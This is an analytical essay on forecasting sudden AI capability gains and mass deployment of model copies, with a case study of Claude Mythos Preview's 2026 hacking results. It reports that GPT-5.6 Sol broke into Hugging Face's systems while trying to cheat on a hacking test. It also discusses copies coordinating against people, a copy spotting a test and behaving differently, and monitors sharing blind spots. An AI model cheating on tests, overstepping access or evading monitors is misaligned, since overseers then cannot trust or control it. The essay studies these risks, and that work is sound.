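Two events from 2025 show that compute alone poorly predicts what a developer will gain. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 that February after greatly increasing pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, although earlier GPT generations had each used roughly a hundred times more than the one before.

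A model can disappoint even when the scaling law holds. In the worked example, a tenfold increase from 100 to 1,000 units lowers the loss from 2.28 to 2.02, but the formula does not guarantee that customers will notice. GPT-4.5 is evidence against assuming that every large jump in compute brings a large jump in ability. Its makers erred in the safe direction, since they got less than they had hoped for.

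Meanwhile, developers were getting far more out of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems, often in maths or programming, and whatever led to correct answers is strengthened. It had used very little compute, so developers could increase it quickly. Transformer reports that for a time it brought gains comparable to those from larger pretraining runs at a tiny fraction of the cost. By late 2025 the gap in cost was closing, and Epoch AI's researchers doubted that the later stages of training could keep growing at the same rate for much more than a year.

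Total training compute is a poor measure of a change like this. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1 percent of the compute used for pretraining and then grows a hundredfold. Total training compute only about doubles. If a rule required a checkpoint test after every fourfold increase in the total, the developer could finish the scale-up without running a test.

Pretraining loss would not reveal the change either. Lourie and colleagues, in their 2026 work on small models, relied on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have much the same abilities, whatever their size or design. But they stress that this holds only while the training data stay the same. Reinforcement learning adds a different kind of experience, so a forecast based on pretraining is a poor guide to the abilities it will bring out. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples was sometimes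 enough to bring out an ability in a model that otherwise scored at chance. Testers who examine a model only right after pretraining could therefore conclude that an ability is far away when a modest amount of further training would produce it.

Developers could do small reinforcement learning runs too, and look for a trend in the results. But there is much less public evidence on how far such trends extend than for pretraining, and companies have little reason to publish it.

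### Which abilities give a sign at smaller scale

The table shows how far ahead each kind of signal has worked. The distances come from different models and tests, so they are only a rough guide.

| What developers want to predict | Signal in smaller or earlier models | How far ahead it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | Loss | 10,000 times the compute |
| Short tasks that small models sometimes complete | Pass rate over many attempts | 1,000 times for selected coding problems, about 100 times for maths problems |
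| Tests on which models still score at chance | Scores after fine-tuning | 2 to 4 times the compute |
| An ability with a known internal mechanism | Formation of an earlier component | About 15 percent of one small training run |
| An ability that appears in only some training runs | Share of runs that succeed | Untested for large models |
| An ability that nobody has thought to test | None | None |

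Small training runs are most promising as a source of warning for long tasks made up of separate steps. A model too weak to carry out a complete cyberattack may still find a flaw or write part of the code, and testers can score each step separately. This works only if they choose the right steps and the steps don't depend on a single skill that no small model has. A later section covers how much warning of this kind preceded Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

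Small training runs are least likely to reveal abilities that depend on one abrupt change inside the network, that a new training method brings out, or that testers have not thought of. Scaling up in smaller steps would help with the first kind only if developers also trained several models at each size or knew which component to monitor. For the second kind, they would need to introduce the new method itself in small steps, regardless of how total compute changed. Scaling more slowly would at least give outsiders time to discover the third kind by chance in a weaker model, as users often do once a model is public.

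When small training runs do give a signal, it shows how often a larger model will succeed, but people still have to decide what success rate is dangerous. Fermi's curve reached zero at layer 56, a point set by physics. A forecast that the next model will complete an attack in 36 percent of attempts, up from 1 percent, includes no such threshold, so developers would have to choose a limit before they saw the result.

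## Running many copies of one model at once

If a model completes an attack in 36 percent of attempts, the harm it could do depends on how many copies are attempting it. A developer can increase the number of copies without changing the model. When training ends, the chips used for it become free to run copies, so the number can go from a few test copies to hundreds of thousands with no new hardware.

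### Why the training chips can run so many copies

Language models predict text in fragments called tokens, each about three-quarters of a word. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token of training text, while generating a token takes about two. The compute that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens could therefore generate about 45 trillion.

A copy that writes ten tokens a second produces about 86 million in 100 days. If training also took 100 days, the same chips could run about 520,000 copies at once (45 trillion ÷ 86 million). The real number would be lower, because chips spend more time waiting for data when they generate text. Berg and Ho assumed that chips reach 40 percent of their top speed in training, while Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes 5 to 30 percent for running models. That lowers the figure to between 65,000 and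 390,000. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate within this range, of about 300,000 copies of GPT-4, each producing ten words a second.

For a company with many customers, switching chips from training to running models adds less capacity than these numbers suggest. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and already used 480,000 of them to run models. Switching all the rest would have multiplied its running capacity by only 2.3. But the number of copies of the newest model can jump from a handful to millions as the company reassigns the chips that ran the old one.

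### From Shulman and Sandberg to Karnofsky

In an early version of the argument, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), the conclusion depended on whether hardware or software would hold back human-level AI for longer. Sandberg summarized their talk in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving little for extra copies. If software is the limit, chips will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once they find those ideas, there will be enough hardware to run many copies immediately, and progress could be very sudden.

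Sandberg therefore expected a gradual change if the software arrived early and a sharp one if it arrived late. But he was considering the cost of running an AI, and with today's methods training is the expensive part. A developer that can barely afford to train a model can still have enough chips to run a huge number of copies, so the jump no longer depends on the software arriving late.

Holden Karnofsky put numbers on this in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumed that the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. Dividing one by the other gives the running time that the training compute would pay for:

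10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is 317 million years of work by one copy, or one year of work by 317 million copies. Karnofsky compares that with 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies running at once also depends on how long training took, which Karnofsky's calculation leaves out. If the chips took a year to perform 10³⁰ operations, they could run 317 million copies. If they took 100 days, there were 3.65 times as many chips, enough for nearly 1.2 billion copies. The compute needed to run each copy matters just as much. Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second is a tenth of the central estimate in the report he drew on, and using that estimate for running alone would lower his total to 32 million. He notes that using the report's central estimates throughout would raise the total, since they also put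 the compute needed for training much higher.

### What the totals depend on

Dean (2025) gives a more detailed forecast in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. He expects the leading company to have about 15 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year and to use 6 percent of them to run AI researchers. In his summary, he estimates that this would support about a million copies thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. His detailed table later in the forecast lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which is about 32 times human speed. The total output in the summary is roughly two and a half times that in the table.

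The hardware assumption looks reasonable so far. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, and if it tripled that total each year, it would have 15.7 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year.

A developer can choose to run fewer copies at a higher speed. In Dean's example, a thousand specialized chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second option makes each copy 30 times faster but cuts total output by a factor of about 15. Dean also assumes that researchers will shrink the model to a fifth of its early-2027 size by the end of that year while making it far more capable.

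Estimating how many human workers the copies equal adds even more uncertainty. Epoch AI tried several methods of making this estimate for OpenAI's 2025 hardware, which it thought could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day.

| What counts as one worker | Workers that OpenAI's chips could match |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ operations a second, a guess at what a brain does | About 100,000 |
| 1 million tokens for each hour of human work | 2.4 million |
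| 100,000 tokens for each hour of human work | 24 million |
| A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours | 80 million |

The two middle rows use the number of tokens that GPT-5 typically needed for software tasks of known length. Epoch AI's final estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. This estimate covers only tasks that the model could do.

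In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents the whole industry could run, where an agent is a continuously running session of a model that carries out tasks. Hardware built with the memory chips expected to ship from 2025 through 2027 could, by their estimate, run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the best models. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the range as 33 to 171 million. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, which is 11 to 58 times as many.

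In November 2026, Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than its raw computing capacity. At that rate, the capacity to run agents doubles every five and a half months. The two can diverge partly because running a model depends heavily on how quickly chips can fetch data from memory, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

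Cheaper models add to this. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. On that trend, a budget that pays for 100,000 copies today would pay for 1.3 million copies of equal ability a year later. The first model to reach a new ability may need to reason at great length on each task, which would make each copy expensive to run. In that case, only a few copies could run at first, and their number would roughly double each quarter as prices fell, which would leave some time to study them.

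### Effects that grow in proportion to numbers

Testing one copy reveals more about the others than testing one employee reveals about a workforce, because the copies start with the same trained weights. Shulman makes this point about emulated human brains. People could exhaustively test copies of a saved emulation to learn about the loyalties every new copy would start with. He adds that copies might change as their experiences diverged, and that deleting them after a limited time would prevent this. AI developers can do something similar by ending a session and starting a new one, although agents that keep notes between sessions can carry changes forward.

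Even if no copy changes, a test can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10 million. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 99.9 percent chance of seeing nothing. If a million copies then each do 100 tasks a day, the behaviour will occur about ten times a day. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which could still mean up to about 30,000 incidents a day.

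In this example, the number of incidents rises in proportion to the number of copies, so a smaller launch would have given warning. With 10,000 copies, an incident would occur about every ten days, and a month's trial would have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one. The methods Jones and colleagues tested for forecasting rare behaviour could also help, but they extrapolated to 100 times as many queries, and predicting a day's work by a million copies from 10,000 tests would mean extrapolating to 10,000 times as many.

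Deliberate misuse can also grow in proportion to the number of copies. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of a widely used browser for about $1,000 each. Someone with $100,000 could run about a hundred such attempts at once. Because anyone can download the model, its developer does not control how many copies people start or how quickly.

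Useful work often grows more slowly than the number of copies. *Why early singularities are softer* argues that 10,000 people working for a year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten years, because some experiments have to finish before anyone can design the next. The same limit applies to copies of a model, although running them faster helps with the thinking between experiments. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed, but he accepts that the physical world or other software may still slow them down.

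### Shared errors and coordination

Using several copies of a model to check one another's work is less safe than it looks. Suppose each checker misses 10 percent of dangerous flaws. If three checkers make independent mistakes, all three will miss a given flaw one time in 1,000. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they might all miss it one time in ten. Testing a single copy can't distinguish these cases, because it gives the same 10 percent figure in both.

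Shared errors also change when failures occur. Copies with independent faults fail at scattered times, so people can fix early cases before many others happen. If an unusual event triggers the same error in every copy, a million can fail on the same day. Developers can test for shared errors with only a few dozen copies, by giving them the same difficult tasks and measuring how often the wrong answers match.

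Coordination is harder to test for. Karnofsky's scenario assumes that AI systems would be willing to work together against people. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from "not fighting" to "fighting" quickly once they see a chance to succeed together. When tested alone, a copy that would join only if a thousand others had joined behaves the same as one that would never join.

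Human crowds give some warning because people differ in how many others must act before they will. The boldest act alone, others join when they see a few, and the authorities notice the first group. Copies of one model might all have nearly the same threshold, which would leave few early rebels to notice. Testers can look for this threshold by placing a copy in a simulated group and varying how many of the others seem to have joined. The result is useful only if the copy believes the simulation, since a copy that suspected a test could decline to join.

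### Behaviour that spreads from copy to copy

Copies running as agents can pass instructions, mistakes or bad habits to one another through messages and shared files. The direct counterpart of k for this kind of spread is the average number of further copies that each affected copy affects.

Suppose every copy can post to a shared message board, and one copy in a thousand reads any given post. A copy that has picked up a harmful instruction posts it once, and 2 percent of readers adopt it and post it in turn. With N copies, each post has N/1,000 readers, so

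k = 0.02 × N/1,000 = N/50,000.

Below 50,000 copies, every outbreak dies out. The average outbreak, counting the first copy, affects 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) copies, the same formula as for subcritical amplification.

| Copies sharing the board | k | Average number affected per outbreak | Inverse of that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 25,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 40,000 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 |
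| 45,000 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | Nearly all of them | – |

The inverse falls in a straight line and reaches zero at 50,000 copies, so a developer could predict the threshold from small trials, as reactor operators do. A developer who went straight from 5,000 copies to a million would have seen the instruction barely spread in the trial. At a million copies, k would be 20, and the instruction would reach nearly every copy within five or six rounds.

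A test of one copy can at best measure the 2 percent. The other factor in k is the number of readers, which depends on how the developer connects the copies. If each copy wrote to a fixed group of 20 colleagues instead of to a board, k would be 0.4 whether there were a thousand copies or a million. A large launch is therefore dangerous in this way only if each copy's contacts grow with the number of copies, or if the launch connects copies that previously worked separately.

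The 2 percent could also be misleading because it is an average over posts and situations. Since the copies are so alike, a well-chosen message might work on nearly all of them. If every reader adopted it, the threshold in the example would fall from 50,000 copies to 1,000. Real outbreaks might be too rare to appear in a short trial, so to get a reading, testers would also need to start some on purpose with a harmless instruction, which would serve the same purpose as a reactor's neutron source.

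Developers might have very little time to respond to an outbreak. Dean's late-2027 copies could write a 400-token post in about a second, so six rounds could be over in less than ten seconds if copies read each post immediately. A developer could stretch the same outbreak over most of a working day by holding every message for an hour.

People couldn't read all the messages. At Dean's figures, 600,000 copies would write 258 million tokens a second, and keeping up would take about 30 million people reading nonstop at 380 words a minute. Other AI models would have to do most of the monitoring. Dean assumes a monitor that costs a tenth as much to run and checks half of all the text, which would add 5 percent to the cost of running the copies. A monitor derived from the same model could have the same blind spots as the copies it watches, so it might be worth paying more for an independent one.

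### Would customers, budgets and chip supply make a launch gradual?

A common reply is that nobody could suddenly put a million new agents to work, because customers need time to find uses for them, companies have limited budgets, and chips arrive slowly. Davidson's report on the speed of AI progress, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, counts a task as readily automatable only if there are enough AI copies to replace everyone doing it and organizations could make the necessary changes within a year. Davidson says his model ignores deployment delays, and he adjusted his own forecast partly to allow for them.

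The supply of chips limits the total number of copies that can run. According to TechSpot's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, that shortfall in high-bandwidth memory will remain at the end of 2027. Epoch AI finds that the four largest AI chip designers already used more than 90 percent of this memory and of advanced packaging capacity in 2025, so there is little production to divert from other uses.

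Demand may also be a limit. Li and Bye calculate that running agents for paying customers on just 20 percent of the projected hardware would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. Even if AI companies' revenue kept growing fivefold annually, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices will probably fall, but the comparison suggests that there could be more agents than customers want.

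So far, customer use has grown over months. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, date the rapid growth of long agent tasks to November 2025 and report that by August 2026 these tasks dominated traffic on chips serving customers. Nine months is fast for an industry, but it gives developers time to notice problems and release fixes.

Even if total use grows gradually, a particular model can launch suddenly. Epoch AI estimated that ChatGPT was handling around 4 billion messages a day by September 2025. A company with that many users can send their requests to a new model without finding new customers. It can switch its existing chips to running copies of the new model in one step, although a cautious company would move the traffic gradually. A shortage of customers could also make a later jump larger. If companies build more capacity than they can sell, the unused chips become the kind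 of hardware overhang that Shulman and Sandberg described.

Karnofsky also warns that if people restrict human-level AI to a small share of the world's chips, anyone who can rent a lot of computing power could still quickly create a large population of copies. He borrows Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." Limiting the number of copies would therefore preserve warning of a sudden scale-up only if people kept to the limit.

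### Copies that work inside the company

The reply is weakest when a developer uses the copies itself, because it already has the chips and doesn't need customers. It gives up some revenue and research, but might accept that if the copies could speed up its own work. Dean expects this shift, forecasting that the share of the leading company's compute used to serve customers will fall from 33 percent in 2024 to 13 percent in late 2027, while the share for internal AI researchers rises from 1 to 6 percent. In his forecast, the company also delays releasing its best models, which would give outsiders less chance to discover a problem.

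Yet the number of copies in Dean's scenario rises by 100,000 a quarter, from 300,000 in the first quarter of 2027 to 600,000 in the fourth. Each copy's ability jumps over the same period, from that of a superhuman programmer to that of a superintelligence. Because the company would repeatedly replace the many copies it already runs with copies of a more capable model, each new model would have hundreds of thousands of copies almost from the start.

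Experiments limit how many copies a company will want, because both need chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if an AI researcher's ideas are no better than the best human researchers', the company should run no copies and spend the compute on experiments. That seems too strong, since copies can also write code and check results, but Dean too favors experiments, giving them nearly six times as much compute as the researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the need to run experiments one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself without extra chips.

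If that objection fails, the number of internal copies could rise very quickly. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives an example in which better algorithms alone take a company from 30,000 expert-level AIs, each thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million at 120 times human speed. Outsiders could not detect this change from satellite images or chip sales.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 was much less dramatic. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the company's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. Tunguz, an investor who summarized the company's figures, writes that a 40-fold rise in compute spending bought three times as many hours of work, which is about 13 times as much compute spending per hour. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in, and a top researcher was directing about four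 agents at once. If these second-hand figures are right, people's attention was limiting what the agents could do. Having people involved also gave the company a chance to see mistakes, and that chance will shrink as agents need less help. The figures provide little information about how agents interact, since they measure spending and hours, not what agents pass to one another.

Launching copies in stages costs less than pausing a large training run, because the remaining chips can keep running the old model, but the size of the stages matters. In the message-board example, going from 10,000 copies to 100,000 raises k from 0.2 to 2 in one step. Doubling from 10,000 instead gives k values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, with average outbreaks of 1.25, 1.7 and 5 copies. A line through the inverses of those averages reaches zero at 50,000 copies, which shows the developer where the threshold is before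 the next doubling crosses it. Companies can do this as easily with internal copies as with public ones, but an outsider would know only if the company had to report it. That depends on the rules for internal use, which a later section covers.

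## A new model generation: Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

For six weeks in early 2026, Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could break into software far more reliably than any model on sale, while almost nobody outside the company could test it. It was a new model generation, well above the previous trend. Anthropic and others published enough test results to work out how much warning there was and who received it.

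### From internal use to general release

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, according to its *System Card* (2026), a long report on the model's abilities and risks. It had first spent 24 hours reviewing the model because of worrying signs during training. On 7 April it announced Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available, mainly because of its hacking ability. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations that maintain important software, for use only in cybersecurity.

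On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Approved organizations could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. The US government had both models withdrawn for a time. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, calls this history "checkered".

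### One score from hundreds of tests

To compare the new model with earlier ones, Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, a method from Epoch AI for combining many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. No model has taken every test, so the method estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit the available results. In the usual formula, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

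1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent.

Suppose two models have abilities of 153 and 161, and a is 0.2. On a benchmark of difficulty 145, they score 83 and 96 percent, and a few faulty questions could hide much of the difference. On a benchmark of difficulty 165, they score 8 and 31 percent. A benchmark therefore separates strong models well only if it is hard enough, and most of Anthropic's were too easy for Mythos Preview. The model solved all 35 problems in Anthropic's version of Cybench, a hacking benchmark, on each of ten attempts. It also beat the best human results on nearly all the tasks that Anthropic had once used to rule out dangerous research ability.

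The original results understated the improvement on one of those research tasks because Anthropic had run it on processors of different speeds. The task is to make a small language model train faster. When Anthropic repeated it in June on identical hardware, Mythos Preview achieved a 61-fold speed-up and Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, achieved a 31-fold one.

### Five months ahead of the line

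Anthropic's best models had improved at a nearly constant rate on the index. A line fitted to their scores up to Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or roughly five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was only 1 point above the line.

The five-month figure is uncertain. When Anthropic recalculated Mythos Preview's score in June, the 95 percent interval ran from 2.7 points below the estimate to 3.9 above. Applying that interval to the 5.8-point lead gives a range of about three to nine months, without counting any error in the line.

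Anthropic also tested whether progress had sped up. Its slope-ratio test fits one slope before an earlier model, called the breakpoint, and another after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. With Opus 4.5 as the breakpoint, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

A single jump would produce much the same range of ratios as progress becoming two to four times faster. If the underlying pace never changed and one model came out 5.8 points above the line, the slope measured over the T years since the breakpoint would be 13.6 + 5.8/T.

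| Time from breakpoint to Mythos Preview | Apparent slope (points a year) | Ratio to the old slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (Opus 4.6) | 48 | 3.6 |
| 4.4 months (Opus 4.5) | 29 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 19 | 1.4 |

The first two ratios are fairly close to Anthropic's. The test can therefore detect that a model is above the line, but distinguishing a one-time jump from a lasting acceleration requires results from later models.

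### What caused the jump

The cause matters because an AI that speeds up AI research could bring the next jump sooner, leaving less time for tests in between. Anthropic concluded that this had not happened, for four reasons:

- **The people responsible said so.** Anthropic interviewed the researchers behind the advances it could identify, and they had received little help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.
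- **The timing is wrong.** The jump reflects work that went into building Mythos Preview, so any AI contribution would have come from weaker, earlier models.
- **Faster staff do not make progress equally fast.** In a survey, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Research also needs compute, and Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.
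- **Early success stories shrank.** Staff made several claims that the model had produced a major research result on its own. When Anthropic checked, the contributions were real but smaller or different from what people had first thought.

If progress grows as a power of productivity, Anthropic's figures imply that a fourfold productivity gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Anthropic in a later assessment, which Anthropic published in September, that the survey may have overstated the gain. The first reason is still the most important, and outsiders mostly have to take it on trust.

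Zvi Mowshowitz has a simpler explanation in *Claude Mythos #3*, part of a newsletter series on the model. Mythos Preview is larger than Anthropic's Opus models, so it gains from its size as well as from the passing of time. His *Opus 4.7 Part 1* cites the position of Opus 4.7, almost exactly on the old line, as further evidence for this view. The two accounts are compatible, since a research advance may have made a larger model worth training. A developer also chooses a model's size before training starts, so Anthropic had reason to expect a model above the line before anyone tested it.

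Observers also disagree about whether the jump was large by the standards of the whole industry. According to Mowshowitz, the writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale and concluded that Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them, with no acceleration across the industry. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the conversion meant anything. Mowshowitz thinks it probably did, but he would still compare Claude models with earlier Claude models, because the same weaknesses hold back all their scores. Naam's comparison is more relevant for a government that can watch every company, while Anthropic's own trend line is better for judging how large a step the company took.

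### Exploiting flaws in software

An average over hundreds of tests can hide a larger jump in one dangerous ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applies a similar method to about fifteen hacking benchmarks. Most measure how well a model can develop an exploit, a working way to take advantage of a software flaw. Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

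Epoch AI explains that some people had seen little difference between the two models because several of the first comparisons used benchmarks on which both scored close to the maximum. Others used an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger, so anyone who had tested only the checkpoint would have badly underestimated it. If the early checkpoint was also about 3 months ahead of trend, more than half of the lead appeared between that checkpoint and the April version.

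Anthropic's own tests used the Firefox browser. In an earlier test, Opus 4.6 made several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in Firefox and succeeded twice. In the new test, a model gets five attempts starting from each of 50 groups of crashes, and has to take control of a browser component that runs without some of Firefox's usual defences. Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably and could use four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

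Almost all the successful attempts relied on the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes the model started from, so the 250 attempts are less independent than they look. But when Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did far better than the older models.

Testers outside the company also found a large improvement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a 73 percent success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

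The rate of complete attacks rose from zero with Opus 4.6 to 30 percent with Mythos Preview. The average number of steps completed rose from 16 to 22, or from 50 to 69 percent of the total. The step count would have given an earlier sign of improvement, as in the 20-step example from the section on small training runs. Because the 30 percent figure comes from only ten attempts, the true rate of complete success could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

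The simulated network had no one defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended company. But the model was still improving when it reached the test's limit of 100 million tokens, so the results may understate its ability. It failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. According to Epoch AI, the institute later found that the April version could finish that simulation too, in 3 of 10 attempts.

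### Weaker evidence on finding flaws

An attacker also has to find a flaw before exploiting it, and it is much less clear that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. After its release, the number of serious flaws that 21 major organizations reported in their software rose to 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI had started a similar programme. Companies might have found many of the same flaws with older models if they had spent as much on searching for them.

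AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This is only partial evidence that those models could find such flaws themselves, because recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

The other case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Curl was a hard test because those tools had already found most of its flaws, so the result is weak evidence about how the model would perform on ordinary software.

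Several Glasswing partners were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, compared the model to an elite security researcher, although the model had not found any new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI thinks the main improvement may be that the model raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying serious flaws, which would let human experts get through more reports. A company with a fixed security budget would notice that improvement, but it is much smaller than the improvement in exploiting flaws.

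### The models that followed

Scores from later models can test whether the faster progress continued, which the slope ratio could not. In June, Anthropic scored Mythos 5 at 161.3 and Mythos Preview at 158.9. The gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks is equivalent to 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old rate. At the 28.8 points a year from the Opus 4.5 breakpoint, the gain would have been about 5 points, and at 67.4 points a year, nearly 12.

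METR also judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend, although even 38 of METR's hardest software tasks were not enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had stayed on the old trend line. Anthropic reported in July that Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above that line.

| Model (2026) | Score in June or July | Score after Anthropic refitted the index in September |
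|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | 158.9 | – |
| Mythos 5 (June) | 161.3 | 159.5 |
| Opus 5 (July) | 162.1 | 160.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | – | 162.0 |

The September scores rise by 2.5 points in about three months, slightly below the old rate. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the whole line upward once, without making later progress faster. That is the best reading of the scores, but they are too imprecise to rule out a modest acceleration. Refitting the index lowered Mythos 5's score by 1.8 points, most of its gain over Mythos Preview, and each score has an interval several points wide.

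Public models may also be an incomplete record. Anthropic mentions two internal models it does not plan to release and says its measures of faster research lag behind events. By August, it was also seeing "early signs of potential acceleration". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes further improvements in coding and reasoning in November, and a lower price than version 5.1.

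Nobody regained the lost time when progress returned to its old rate. If a line shifts up by five months' progress and then continues at its old slope, every later level of ability also arrives five months early.

Another developer soon made a similar jump in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) places OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, like the Mythos models, far above the earlier trend. By July, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 could consistently take over the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had taken over in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. Epoch AI argues that benchmarks had given good reason to expect that such models could do this. Mythos Preview's results, published about three months earlier, were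 thus an early warning of what another company's models would be able to do.

### What people could have known beforehand

AI hacking showed signs of rapid improvement before Mythos Preview. Scores on Cybench had risen from 17 to 100 percent in eighteen months, according to the writer Scott Alexander, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Alexander argues that most of the progress was continuous and only looks sudden on a test that requires complete success. In February, Alan (2026) reported in *The Memo* that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws. The model's two successful Firefox exploits were perhaps the closest parallel to a neutron count below criticality, since they showed that it could already exploit flaws, but very rarely.

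No one could tell from this when a reliable version would arrive. Someone who relied on the old trend would have expected Anthropic to reach Mythos Preview's general level in about September and its hacking level in about November. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally just 19 days after releasing its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and announced it two months after that release. Mowshowitz, who had expected something like Mythos soon, thinks the timing surprised even Anthropic.

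People inside Anthropic knew more. Results during training suggested a very capable model, and staff could compare checkpoints. From 24 February, they could also learn from using the model daily. Even so, Anthropic says it found mistakes late in its evaluations that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

The announcement came 42 days after internal use began. During that time, Anthropic gave early versions of the model to some outside users and asked METR, Epoch AI and government bodies to test it before release. But Anthropic chose who took part, and nobody without access could check the results. Most companies whose software was at risk learned about the model on 7 April. Mowshowitz describes the White House, which had not believed warnings about this kind of AI, as racing to respond.

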